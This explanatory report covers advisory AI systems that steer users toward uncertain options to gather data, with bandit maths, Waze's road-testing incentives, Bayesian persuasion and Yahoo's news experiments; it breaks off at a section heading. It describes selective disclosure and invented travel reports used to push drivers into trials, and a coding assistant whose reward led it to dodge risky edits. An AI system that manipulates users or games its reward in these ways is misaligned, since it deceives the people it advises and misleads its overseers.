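# Advisory AI that steers people's choices to generate informative data

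## How a reward for learning changes the best advice

Many software systems give people advice and then learn from what happens when people take it. A navigation app suggests a road and times the drive. A news site picks a headline and records whether the reader clicks. This report calls such systems advisers. They recommend, rank, route or answer, and leave the choice to the person. One adviser, made by the AI coding company Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that this model handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains it on which suggestions people accept and which they reject.

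If nobody takes a certain road, an adviser gets no data about it, and its advice about that road never improves. The adviser may therefore do better in the long run by sending some people to options on which it has little data, even when another option looks better for those people today. Researchers call this *exploration*, which means choosing an option partly to learn from its outcome. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence.

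The standard model of the conflict is the *bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly picks among options, sees the outcome only of the one it picked, and balances exploration against exploitation. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. The model was first used in medical trials, where doctors hoped to get useful data while harming as few patients as possible. The algorithm needs to explore only because it can't see the outcomes of the options it didn't pick. Slivkins contrasts the news site, which never finds out how a headline it didn't show would have done, with an investor who buys one stock each morning but has no reason to experiment, because the results of all the others are available that evening.

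### One choice, four rewards

Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two options. Option A has a long record and is worth 60 to anyone who takes it. Option B is new. Its value is the same for everyone, either 80 or 20 with equal odds, and one trial reveals which. The best recommendation for the next person depends on what the designers reward the adviser for.

If they reward this person's outcome, the best advice is A, because its 60 beats B's average of 50. The same holds for everyone who comes after, so nobody tries B. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) points out that people choosing for themselves have the same problem, because each would rather pick the option that looks better now and let someone else try the other.

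If the designers reward the total over all users, the best recommendation depends on how many people are still to come. The first person to try B gets 10 less on average than with A. Half the time B turns out to be worth 80, and each later person gains 20. The other half of the time the adviser goes back to A, and later people lose nothing. Each later person therefore gains 10 on average. With *n* people still to come, trying B yields 50 + 70*n* in total and staying with A yields 60 + 60*n*, so B is the better recommendation when *n* is more than one.

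The philosopher Askell (2017) works through a medical version in *The Moral Value of Information*. A doctor is prescribing a new drug that adds either two or ten years of life, with equal odds, while the established drugs add five on average. A $5,000 trial would show which is true of the new drug. Without the trial, the doctor's patients gain six years on average. With it, they gain ten or five, depending on the result, for an average of seven and a half. Askell puts the break-even point at 2,000 patients, though the talk's figures suggest about 200. At $100 a course, $5,000 would otherwise buy 50 courses of the new drug, worth 300 years of life, and each later patient gains 1.5 years from the trial. The new drug already looks better than the established ones, and the trial is worthwhile because it might give the doctor a reason to stop prescribing it.

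Now suppose the designers reward *information gain*, the amount an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty, measured in bits. The uncertainty in a set of possibilities with probabilities *p* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is one bit if B has two equally likely values. A trial of B reduces this uncertainty to zero and so earns one bit. Another use of A earns nothing, so the adviser recommends B.

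It would recommend B just as readily if B were worth 0 or 40. The trial would still yield one bit of information, but the person would lose 40 on average, and no later person could benefit, because B is worse than A even when it is worth 40.

A reward for accurate forecasts has the opposite effect. The adviser can forecast A's outcome exactly, whereas its best forecast for B is 50, which misses by 30 whichever way B turns out. It recommends A. (Where a forecast can itself change what people do, accuracy has further effects.)

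| What the reward measures | B worth 80 or 20 | B worth 0 or 40 |
|---|---|---|
| This person's outcome | A | A |
| Everyone's outcomes | B, if more than one person follows | A |
| Information | B | B |
| Forecast accuracy | A | A |

In practice, a designer is more likely to add a bonus for information to a reward for outcomes than to reward information alone. The right size for that bonus is hard to set. With 100 people to come, the bit about the 80-or-20 option is worth 1,000 points to them in total and the bit about the 0-or-40 option is worth nothing, yet a flat bonus per bit rewards both equally. Above 40 points per bit, the adviser recommends the useless trial as well as the useful one. A bonus between 10 and 40 points leads it to recommend only the useful one, but only because of the particular numbers in this example.

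Real outcomes are also noisy, so one trial rarely shows which option is better. Slivkins analyses a simple procedure that picks between two options at random until the data clearly favour one. The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the options. If the difference is halved, about four times as many people have to take part, but each person who gets the worse option loses half as much, so the total loss roughly doubles.

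### Surprise and information

A reward for surprise can lead to very different advice from a reward for information. The surprise of an outcome is −log₂ of the probability that the forecast gave it. Every flip of a coin known to be fair therefore has one bit of surprise but gives no information about the coin. Askell compares a coin that someone has flipped a million times, with about half the flips landing heads, to a coin nobody has tested. The sensible estimate for the next flip is 50% in both cases. Five heads in a row would barely change the estimate for the tested coin but would change it a good deal for the untested one. The next flip has one bit of surprise for either coin, but if every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the untested coin's first flip also gives about 0.28 bits of information about its bias.

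Suppose there is also an option C that pays either 80 or 20, drawn at random separately for each person, at odds everybody knows. An adviser rewarded for surprise gets one bit every time someone chooses C, but only one bit in total from B, which is predictable after the first try. The adviser therefore eventually recommends C to everyone. Each person gets 10 less on average than they would from A, and nobody learns anything because the odds were already known.

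Machine-learning researchers know this failure as the "noisy TV" problem. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes how an agent rewarded for prediction error learns to keep watching a screen of static, because static never becomes predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the problem to a reward that cannot separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that no amount of data would reduce. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), designers responded by rewarding the rate at which errors shrink rather than the errors themselves, and some later designs use expected information gain.

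In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) compared a reward for surprise with a reward for information gain in a toy setting. A machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, an agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and keeping a display of random digits and colours running. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but switches off the display. They proved that an agent rewarded for surprise chooses the display if it discounts future reward by any amount. An agent rewarded for information gain chooses to inspect the machine.

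Information gain also has weaknesses. With no discounting and an unlimited future, both choices in the alarm problem yield the same two bits in total, because a long enough silence makes a later ring very unlikely. The reward then no longer favours inspecting. Viteri and colleagues tried two other rules, which reward the agent for how far its beliefs move. Under both, learning three facts one at a time scored higher than learning four facts at once, because several small movements added up to a larger reward than one large movement. Anyone auditing an adviser with a "curiosity" reward would therefore need to know the exact formula.

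### Where the motive comes from

An explicit bonus is the most visible way to give an adviser a motive to gather data. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a common design that scores each option by its average result so far plus a term for the uncertainty, then picks the highest score. This judges each option by its plausible best case. B's best case of 80 beats A's 60, so the adviser recommends trying B. If B is worth 0 or 40, its best case is below 60 and the adviser doesn't recommend it. This kind of bonus therefore avoids the useless trial that a flat reward per bit can cause. Researchers have also tried rewarding chatbots for what they learn about the person they are advising.

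A long horizon can also make B the better recommendation without any bonus. The adviser rewarded for everyone's outcomes recommended B only because later people counted. Suppose the stream of people never ends and each person counts for a fraction γ of the one before. The later people then have a combined weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). The trial loses 10 for the first person and gains 10 for each unit of later weight, so B is the better recommendation whenever γ is above one half.

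AI systems trained only for payoff can learn to explore when they can use what they learn later. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to choose among three slot machines for payoff alone. The model played the same machines for a run of rounds before new ones replaced them. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect knowledge, the model scored 0.70 when runs averaged 30 rounds, against 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in. When each run lasted one round, so the model could not reuse what it learned, the score fell to 0.04. Cutting the model's memory to 32 tokens also reduced its score to about zero.

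The horizon mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts had expected. With the slot machines, training with no weight on future rounds made no noticeable difference. They attribute this to the model choosing almost at random while it has little evidence, much as Thompson sampling does. In a maze task, the same change cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Total payoff measures exploration only indirectly, and the model pulled the levers itself instead of advising anyone. But the conditions that mattered most were memory and recurring situations, which commercial recommenders have in abundance.

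The motive can also come from how the staff choose which version to release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that AI development favours whatever behaviour causes its own selection, and that developers' release decisions are part of that selection. Companies often make these decisions with an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, give the example of a social network that shows some users a new ranking of their feed and counts likes as a stand-in for advertising revenue. Suppose the staff instead measured how well a model trained on each version's data predicts what users do. A version that happens to send more people to unfamiliar options would produce more varied data and might well score better, so the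 staff would keep it. After enough rounds, the service would explore even though no code rewards exploration and nobody on the staff asked for it.

Behaviour alone won't reveal which of these sources is at work, or whether any is. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrained its coding assistant, Composer, on users' responses to its output, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. At one point, Composer also began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. To an outsider, this would have looked like information-seeking, but it happened because the reward penalised bad edits but not code that Composer never wrote. Staff noticed the rate of edits dropping and changed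 the reward.

### Who pays for the trial

*Ethical Considerations When Companies Study* (Meyer, 2018) reports that by 2016 Google was running over 10,000 experiments a year, and a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing was taking part in about fifteen on any given day. In the United States, research institutions must submit studies on people to an institutional review board (IRB), which checks their ethics and consent procedures, but Polonioli and colleagues note that companies running A/B tests have no such duty. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) proposed that systems that automatically experiment on users should follow three principles familiar from medical research: protect people's autonomy, minimise their risk, and distribute the risk fairly. Bird and colleagues considered this urgent because such systems were reaching transport and healthcare. Applying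 the principles to a particular adviser means asking who bears the burden of the exploration, who benefits, whether the person knows, and whether they can decline.

In the example, the first person to try B loses 10 on average, but the actual result is either a gain of 20 or a loss of 40. Raghavan and colleagues describe this as a burden that future users impose on the present one. People who never see the new option can also lose out. Companies often keep a *holdout group* of users on the old version to measure the effect of a change. If B proves to be worth 80, everyone in that group misses out on the extra 20 for as long as the measurement lasts.

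The losses from exploration can also fall unevenly between groups. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) raises this problem for medical trials that adapt as results come in. Raghavan and colleagues constructed a case, motivated by driving directions, in which a minority's losses keep growing when a standard algorithm learns from everybody but stay bounded when it learns from the minority alone. The effect reverses in a slight variation of the case, and they proved that no algorithm can always achieve the better of the two results.

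Sometimes an adviser can learn without giving anyone worse advice. Raghavan and colleagues also showed that if users' circumstances vary enough, an adviser that always gives each person the best-looking option learns almost as fast as any other. Some people will have their own reasons to choose B, and the adviser can learn from their results. An operator who says that exploration is necessary should be able to explain why the variation among its users isn't enough.

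A commuter who makes the same choice every morning loses 10 on the first day and gains 10, on average, on each day after that. A tourist who is passing through also loses 10, but only other people benefit from what is learned. When B is worth 0 or 40, no user benefits, though the operator may still have a use for the data.

Whether the person knows the odds is an awkward question, because someone who knew them and cared only about their own outcome would choose A. To get them to choose differently, the operator can pay them 10 to make up the difference, appeal to their public spirit, or disclose only part of what the data show. Partial disclosure is the cheapest option and the hardest to defend. An adviser by definition leaves the choice to the person, but partial disclosure weakens this right to decline, because the choice is worth little to someone who can't tell a trial from ordinary advice.

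## Navigation apps: getting drivers to try unfamiliar roads

Waze, a navigation app created in 2009, works out its maps and traffic speeds from the phones of its roughly 180 million monthly users. Waze explains on its help pages that it needs accurate data on all the neighbouring roads, as well as the one a driver usually takes, to find the best route.

Some of the app's mistakes correct themselves. If it overestimates a road's speed, it sends drivers there, and their trips bring the estimate down. A Q&A page on Waze's site, which volunteer map editors maintain, asks drivers who doubt a suggested route to take it a few times anyway if it isn't far out of their way. Driving their preferred road instead won't correct the data on the suggested one.

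Underestimates of a road's speed last longer, because drivers who follow the app's advice never make the trips that would correct them. Waze's *Routing server*, another community page, describes a road that people mostly use at 5 p.m., when traffic moves at 12 miles an hour. At 10 a.m. the road is clear and cars could do 60, but the app has no morning data, so it uses the 5 p.m. speed and sends everyone another way.

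### Points and cherries

Waze first used a game to get drivers to try unfamiliar roads. Roads that nobody had driven since they appeared on the map were shown as lines of dots, and a driver who took one became a Pac-Man-like character eating the dots. The volunteers' page lists 5 points for a mile of ordinary driving, 16 for a mile of dots and 64 for recording a mile of new road. It also includes a warning to treat dotted roads with caution, because the map is more likely to be wrong there.

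Waze used "road goodies" to target particular gaps in its map. VentureBeat reported that the company put hammers, cherries and presents on the map wherever it had found problems, and gave drivers extra points for driving over them. If two streets on the map seemed to meet but didn't connect, for example, Waze put a goodie at the likely junction. A driver who went to collect it showed that the streets did meet. Gizmodo's *Waze Turn-By-Turn App Lets You Play Pac-Man With Your Car* described the scheme as a ploy to get free labour but didn't object to it, and joked about drivers following fake treasure into ravines. Gizmodo said the points brought only prestige, but VentureBeat mentions one exception, an opening contest with Amazon gift cards worth up to $500 for the three highest scorers.

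Waze used the cherries to steer drivers toward roads it wanted data on, but drivers could see the cherries, had a fair idea what they were for, and could ignore them. Waze has also recruited volunteers to try new routing methods on separate servers before releasing them to everyone.

### The claim about secret test routes

A more troubling claim is that Waze also sends drivers on test routes without telling them. The main evidence is one sentence in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014), where Kremer, Mansour and Perry write that Waze's president and cofounder admitted, in an online recording, that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. They add that Waze must be careful how often it "sacrifices" drivers in this way, or people will stop using it.

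The University of Warwick's *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2013) repeats the story and calls such a person a "test" driver. But it is a popular article by the same three researchers about the same work, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim. Neither account quotes the cofounder directly or gives figures for how often this happened or how much time drivers lost.

However, the little that is known about Waze's routing suggests that it discourages exploration. According to *Routing server*, Waze adds a five-second penalty for every junction on a newly created road until vehicles have driven it. *User:Imper1um/Overhaul/FAQ*, a volunteer's draft on Wazeopedia, says the app tries to avoid unconfirmed roads on long trips. But *Routing server* says it relies partly on observation and speculation. Waze doesn't publish the details of its routing, unlike the news and video services whose engineers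 have described their bandit algorithms.

Researchers also disagree on how to model the company. Li and Duan (2024), in *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games*, treat Waze and Google Maps as services that share all useful traffic information with everyone, which would rule out secret tests.

An odd route is little evidence that a navigation app is testing an unfamiliar road. PhoneArena's *Users complain that Waze has lost its way* collects complaints from drivers whom the app sent miles out of their way, but a map error or an outdated speed could also cause such detours. An app might also send people down different roads to spread the traffic. *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* analyses a navigation system that already knows how every road responds to traffic, and so has nothing to explore, but still gains by steering some drivers away from the route they would have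 picked. To identify a test, an investigator would need the app's estimates from the moment it gave the advice, showing that it chose a route it had estimated to be worse. Only the company has those estimates. Waze most likely did run such tests at some point before 2014, on a scale that nobody outside the company can judge.

### Two roads and full disclosure

Economists and computer scientists have worked out when such steering could work on drivers who understand what the app is doing. They study *incentivized exploration*, which means getting self-interested people to try uncertain options by paying them or giving them selective information.

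The basic case has two roads, each with a fixed value that nobody knows at first. Suppose road 1 is worth 0.8 with probability 2/3 and 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. Road 2 is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. Drivers arrive one at a time, know these odds, and care only about their own trip. The first driver takes road 1, and the app records its value.

Now suppose the app tells everyone the result. The second driver tries road 2 if road 1 turned out to be worth 0.2, but if it turned out to be worth 0.8, that driver and everyone after take road 1. Two times out of three, nobody ever tries road 2, although it is the better road in half of those cases. A single trial of road 2 would have made each later driver better off by 0.1 on average. More generally, Slivkins proves that the chance that fully informed drivers never try the second road is at least the difference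 between the two roads' average values.

Kremer and colleagues give a much graver example of the effects of disclosure. An Israeli court ordered the government to disclose the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The figures were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to have the operation abroad. These transplants virtually stopped in Israel, which left the hospitals little chance to produce better evidence.

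### Selective advice

An app that recommends a road without giving its reasons can get drivers to try unfamiliar roads more often than one that reveals everything. Suppose it always recommends road 2 when road 1 is bad, and sometimes when road 1 is good. A driver who hears "take road 2" can't tell which case applies. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*. The better-informed party commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the other party knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions from each message. Slivkins compares it to a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to seek, knowing how a judge will reason about it.

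The driver will follow the advice only if it is *Bayesian incentive-compatible*. This means that no other road has a higher expected value, given the recommendation, the odds and the app's rule, and assuming that earlier drivers followed their advice.

The table shows how often the app can recommend road 2 when road 1 is good, and what happens to the second driver as that frequency rises.

| How often the app recommends road 2 when road 1 is good | Chance that the driver tries road 2 | Expected value of road 1 after hearing "take road 2" | Driver's expected payoff |
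|---|---|---|---|
| Never (same as full disclosure) | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| A quarter of the time | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Half the time (the limit) | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Always | 0, because the driver ignores the advice | 0.6 | 0.60 |

At a probability of one half, road 1 is equally likely to be good or bad when the app recommends road 2. Road 1 is then worth 0.5 on average, the same as road 2, so the driver is indifferent. If the probability is just under one half, the driver follows the recommendation. Slivkins proves that under any messaging rule, the chance of getting the driver onto road 2 can approach, but not exceed, (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 − 0.5), which is 2/3.

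The last column shows that the doubling leaves the second driver worse off than honest information would. With no app, that driver would take road 1 and expect 0.6. Honest information raises this to 0.7. At the limit of selective advice it falls back to 0.6, so the extra exploration cancels the driver's entire gain from the app's information.

Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, see this as a guarantee of fairness, since exploration leaves nobody worse off on average than if they had ignored the app. That is true, but compared with an honest app, the driver loses 0.1 on average, and a driver who takes road 2 when road 1 is good loses 0.3.

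The guarantee doesn't rule out useless trials either. If road 2 were worth 0.7 or 0.3 instead of 1 or 0, its average would still be 0.5 and the same advice would persuade the same drivers, even though road 2 could never be better than a road 1 worth 0.8. Mansour and colleagues point out that a planner could use their method to have people explore the *worst* options in detail, perhaps to ban them later. They also allow for a seller who favours expensive products. Incentive compatibility limits how much an adviser can harm the people it advises, whatever the adviser is trying to learn.

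### Paying drivers to explore

Alternatively, the planner can pay drivers. In a 2014 model by Peter Frazier and co-authors, which Mansour and colleagues describe, the planner offers a payment with each recommendation and doesn't rely on knowing more than the driver. Waze's points were a mild version of this.

In the two-road example, guaranteeing that the second driver tries road 2 takes a larger payment if the app reveals what road 1 is worth. If the app reveals nothing, the driver expects 0.6 from road 1 and 0.5 from road 2, and will switch for 0.1. If it reveals road 1's value, the driver needs 0.3 when road 1 is good and nothing when it is bad, which averages 0.2, twice as much. But the driver then ends up with 0.7 on average, including the payment, compared with 0.6 if the app reveals nothing, so the driver loses the 0.1 that the company saves by withholding the information.

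Kremer and colleagues conclude that a planner with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second driver. No one has tried road 2 at that point, so a recommendation to take it can't be based on anyone's good experience there.

Mansour and colleagues raise two objections to payment. First, it can attract an unrepresentative group. Money for joining a medical trial appeals more to poorer patients, and discounts attract price-sensitive customers. Drivers who detour for cherries may likewise differ from ordinary commuters. Second, payment can't fully make up for some losses, such as a bad outcome in a medical trial, though this objection is weak when the loss is a few extra minutes on the road.

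### Hiding exploration in good advice

Real apps have many users and noisy data, which makes the best rule hard to calculate. Slivkins describes a simpler method called *hidden persuasion*. With a small probability ε, the app recommends a road its designers want to learn about. The rest of the time, it recommends the road that looks best. Drivers can't tell which kind of recommendation they have received, but they follow it because it is very likely to be good.

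The method is safe if ε is below one third of the average of *G*. Here *G* is road 2's expected advantage given the app's data, counted as zero whenever road 1 looks better. In the example, *G* is 0.3 with probability 1/3, so its average is 0.1 and ε can be up to 1/30. At that rate, one in sixteen drivers sent to road 2 is sent there as a test. The second driver expects 0.693, barely less than with full disclosure. The true limit on ε in this example is one half, as the table shows. The general rule sets a much lower limit because it has to work for any odds and for anything the designers might want to test.

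An exploration rate that is safe at the start stays safe, because more data can only raise the average of *G*. But limiting exploration slows learning. If the app explores with only one recommendation in 30, the losses while it learns can be up to 30 times those of an algorithm that could give drivers orders. Mansour and colleagues found that the losses from having to persuade people can in some cases grow exponentially with the number of options.

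Kremer and colleagues worked out the best rule for a long line of drivers and two roads whose values never change. The worse road 1 turns out to be, the earlier in the line the app sends someone to test road 2. Later drivers are easier to persuade, because a recommendation of road 2 might mean somebody has already tried it and found it better. The number of drivers who take the worse road stays below a fixed limit, however long the line is.

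The app does even better if drivers know only roughly where they are in line, such as before, during or after rush hour. Each driver then has an incentive to find out their exact place.

### What the argument assumes

These results require drivers to know the odds, know the app's rule and calculate correctly. Slivkins notes that real people may instead dislike risk, resent being singled out for a test, or refuse advice that comes without evidence. Mansour and colleagues relax one requirement with an algorithm that needs only limited knowledge of what drivers believe and works even if drivers' beliefs differ, as long as those beliefs are compatible with the planner's.

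Too much trust may be a bigger problem than too little. Google's *Your drives have never been smarter* says Waze will show users why it suggested a less direct route, so that they will know it is "making the best recommendation". A driver who believes that about every recommendation will follow it, however often the app uses drivers to test roads. In the model, only the driver's scepticism keeps exploration below one half. If the app always sent trusting drivers to road 2, they would expect 0.5, less than they would get without the app.

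The model avoids this by assuming that the app must follow its rule. A driver who sees only one trip can't check whether it does. Mansour and colleagues suggest that users might verify the rule themselves or through a third party, but if the algorithm is secret, only an auditor with access to the company's records could do so.

According to Waze's *View alternative routes*, drivers can look at other routes before setting off and decline a change during the trip. If the app shows its actual travel-time estimates for those routes, drivers will see the information that selective advice has to conceal. Altering the estimates would mean making false statements, as OkCupid did when it misstated match scores.

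Researchers usually also assume that the planner wants what is best for users as a whole. Kremer and colleagues defend this assumption for the travel site TripAdvisor, which earns money from advertising and so needs visitors. They argue that it attracts the most visitors by serving the average user well. But a company may have its own uses for data. *Routing server* describes Waze's detailed speed records as something the company sells or plans to sell. Someone might buy a record of a slow road even if it never improves anybody's route.

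*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, July 2026) examines what happens when drivers have their own sources of information, such as someone who hears a traffic report on the radio and ignores the app. In the paper's main case, road 1 is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and road 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each driver has a 50% chance of knowing every earlier result. If road 1 turns out to be worth more than 0.4, an informed driver will refuse to try road 2. The app can't identify informed drivers, so if it gives only advice that every driver would accept, it never explores.

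The solution is to let drivers refuse. The app keeps recommending road 2 from time to time until an uninformed driver accepts, which doesn't take long when half of them are uninformed. The app still learns about road 2, but the drivers who know least do all the exploring. If every driver knows the history, no message will get them to try road 2.

Chakarov and colleagues also drop the assumption that drivers follow the app when they are indifferent. In one case, road 1 is worth exactly 0.5 and road 2 is worth anything from 0 to 1, so the two roads are equal on average. If the first driver takes road 2, the app sends the next driver its measured value. If the first driver takes road 1, the app sends a random number between 0.5 and 1, which looks just like a good measurement of road 2. A driver who receives a number above 0.5 knows that it may be random. The roads are still equal on average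 if it is, but road 2 is better if the number is a real measurement, so trying road 2 is the only sensible choice. This deceives nobody in the model, where every driver knows the rule, but app users who hadn't read the rule would be getting an invented travel report.

The app can fail completely if drivers are even slightly reluctant to switch roads. Chakarov and colleagues consider drivers who won't change roads to save a minute. In their example, one road is worth 1 or 0 with equal odds and the other is always worth close to 0.5, so the averages are almost the same. Every driver can reasonably stay on the second road, and no message from the app is sure to make them switch. If they all stay, then half the time they miss a road worth about twice as much.

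### When drivers get in each other's way

So far, one driver's choice has affected others only through the data it produces. On real roads, telling drivers that a road is fast also adds traffic to it. Meigs, Parise and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing*, studied drivers who make the same trip repeatedly and can therefore benefit from their own exploration.

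In one example, 40 drivers choose between two roads on two occasions, say two mornings. The safe road takes 10 minutes plus one for every driver on it, or 50 if everyone uses it. The risky road takes either 0.9 or 150 minutes for every driver on it, and its condition is the same on both mornings. At even odds, a driver who tries the risky road alone expects to spend about 75 minutes on the first morning, 25 more than on the safe road with everyone else. If the risky road turns out to be good and nobody else finds out, that driver can use it alone the next morning and save 49 minutes. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a good road is above a threshold of just over 50%.

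If the app tells everyone, about 26 drivers crowd onto the good road the next morning, and the trip takes about 23 minutes. That makes the explorer's reward much smaller, so nobody will explore unless the chance of a good road is at least 57%.

Between those two figures, telling some drivers is better than telling no one, and telling everyone is worst. At a 55% chance, nobody explores under full disclosure, and every trip takes 50 minutes. If only the explorer learns the result, the average trip on the second morning falls to about 48 minutes when the road is good. Meigs and colleagues' equations show that the app can cut that average to about 24 minutes by sending 18 other drivers along with the explorer. If it sent a 19th, exploring would no longer be worthwhile.

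In the two-road example, the app withheld information from the driver it wanted to explore. Here, the explorer knows the risk and accepts it, and the app withholds the result from some of the drivers who didn't explore, to preserve the explorer's reward.

Information alone can't get drivers to do all the worthwhile exploration. If 40 people stood to benefit, a planner who could give orders would send one driver to explore even if the road had only about a 5% chance of being good. At those odds, the driver would lose about 90 minutes on average over the two mornings, even if they had the road to themselves on the second morning whenever it proved good. No selective message can make up for that loss, so the app would have to pay the driver.

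Over many mornings, drivers also learn by watching the traffic. If the safe road suddenly empties, those still on it can work out that the other road is good. Meigs and colleagues' scheme therefore lets more drivers onto the good road after the first day. It also includes a threat that if anyone disobeys, the app will share all its information with everyone from then on. Drivers would then crowd any good road until it was no faster than the safe one, and nobody would gain from the app's data.

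Li and Duan extended the problem to many uncertain roads and drivers who remember their own past trips. They proved that total travel time can be arbitrarily far above the minimum, whether the app shares everything or hides everything. Their solution gives each driver a partly random recommendation that depends on which roads that driver has recently seen, and comes close to the best possible result.

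## News and video recommenders that show uncertain items on purpose

Engineers at Yahoo and Google have published detailed accounts of how they test articles and videos on their users, whereas outsiders can only guess whether Waze tests roads on its drivers. An early account, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), is about choosing which story to feature for each visitor to Yahoo's front page. Editors refreshed the pool of stories every hour, and many visitors had no history on the site, so Yahoo always had stories whose appeal it didn't know.

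The simplest way to find out which stories readers will click is *ε-greedy*. With a small probability ε, the site shows a random story, and otherwise it shows the one with the highest click rate so far. This wastes some traffic, because a random pick is as likely to be a story already known to have a low click rate as one with no click data.

Li and colleagues proposed a more selective rule called *LinUCB*, short for linear upper confidence bound. It has four steps:

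1. Describe the visitor by a short list of numbers, **x**. Yahoo used six. Five measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was always 1.
2. For each story, predict the chance of a click as **x**·**θ**, where **θ** is a set of weights fitted to the clicks of people who have already seen that story.
3. Add a bonus of α√(**x**ᵀ**A**⁻¹**x**). The matrix **A** accumulates the descriptions of everyone who has seen the story, so the bonus is large if few similar people have seen it. The designer chooses α.
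4. Show the story with the highest total, record whether the visitor clicks, and update that story's **θ** and **A**.

Suppose the description contains only the constant 1. The bonus is then α/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the site has shown the story. With α at 0.2, an old story with a 5% click rate after 9,999 showings scores 5% + 0.2% = 5.2%. A newer story with a 4% click rate after 99 showings scores 4% + 2% = 6%, so the site shows the newer one. If its click rate stays at 4%, its score drops below 5.2% after about 280 showings, and the site goes back to the old story. By then, about 180 more readers have seen a story that looked worse for them.

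Li and colleagues point out that the bonus is closely related to information gain. In a standard statistical model, showing a story once more reduces uncertainty about its weights by ½ log₂(1 + **x**ᵀ**A**⁻¹**x**) bits, which increases with the bonus. LinUCB is therefore a practical example of adding an information bonus to a reward for clicks.

*Thompson sampling* uses chance instead of a bonus. It draws a random value for each option, with each value's chance of being drawn set by how likely it is on the evidence, and picks the option with the highest draw. In the earlier example, option A is worth 60 and option B is equally likely to be worth 80 or 20. The draw for B is 80 half the time, so the first person has an even chance of getting B. If B were instead worth either 0 or 40, no draw could beat 60 and nobody would get B. An option's chance of being picked always equals the probability,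 on present evidence, that it is the best one.

### Clicks on Yahoo's front page

Li and colleagues compared the methods on data from May 2009, when Yahoo showed randomly chosen stories to a random sample of visits. The test week had about 36 million of these visits. The researchers replayed the log in order instead of running LinUCB on live traffic. For each visit, they worked out which story a method would have chosen, and kept the visit only if the reader had seen that story. With 20 stories in the pool, they would keep about one visit in 20. They proved that these visits give an unbiased estimate of how the method would have done live, provided that visits are independent of one another.

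They imagined Yahoo using each method on one group of readers to estimate click rates, then showing everyone else the story with the highest estimate. The table gives the click rates for both groups, scaled so that the rate for randomly chosen stories is 1.

| Method | Readers the method explores on | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| Uncertainty bonus, ignoring who the reader is | 1.57 | 1.59 |
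| ε-greedy with descriptions of readers | 1.31 | 1.77 |
| LinUCB | 1.65 | 1.80 |

LinUCB's main result was a click rate 12.5% higher than plain ε-greedy's, 1.80 compared with 1.60. Most of that gain came from using descriptions of the readers, as ε-greedy reached 1.77 with the same descriptions. The smarter exploration mattered much more to the readers in the exploring group, whose click rate rose from 1.31 to 1.65. It also mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shares information between stories beat plain ε-greedy by 20%.

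### Why randomness makes data useful

Yahoo could test new methods on its old log because it had chosen at random which story each visitor saw. Few services would show random items to everyone, but they can get much of the same benefit by showing each item with a known probability and recording that probability. When analysts use the log to evaluate a different policy, they divide each response by the probability that the item was shown. If the site showed an item with probability 0.02, each response to it counts 50 times.

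Suppose a site has 5,000 visits from sports fans and 5,000 from other people. It shows a sports story to fans with probability 0.5 and to the others with probability 0.02. Of the 2,500 fans who see the story, 500 click, and of the 100 others who see it, 4 click. The raw click rate is 504 out of 2,600, or 19%. This overstates the rate the site would get if it showed the story to everyone, because nearly all the people who saw it were fans. Counting each fan's click twice and each other click 50 times gives 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 clicks from 10,000 visits, or 12%. This is correct, since half the visits are from fans, who click 20% of the time, and half are from others, who click 4% of the time.

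The weights also magnify random variation. One click more or less from the 100 non-fans changes the estimate by half a percentage point. If the site had never shown them the story, weighting couldn't help, because the log would contain none of their responses. An operator that wants to evaluate future policies therefore has a reason to keep showing people items that look wrong for them, at least occasionally. Some health apps set a minimum chance for each option for this reason. Thompson sampling produces this kind of data as long as the evidence leaves real doubt about which item is best, but LinUCB doesn't, because it always shows the item with the highest score.

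### Google's study of short videos

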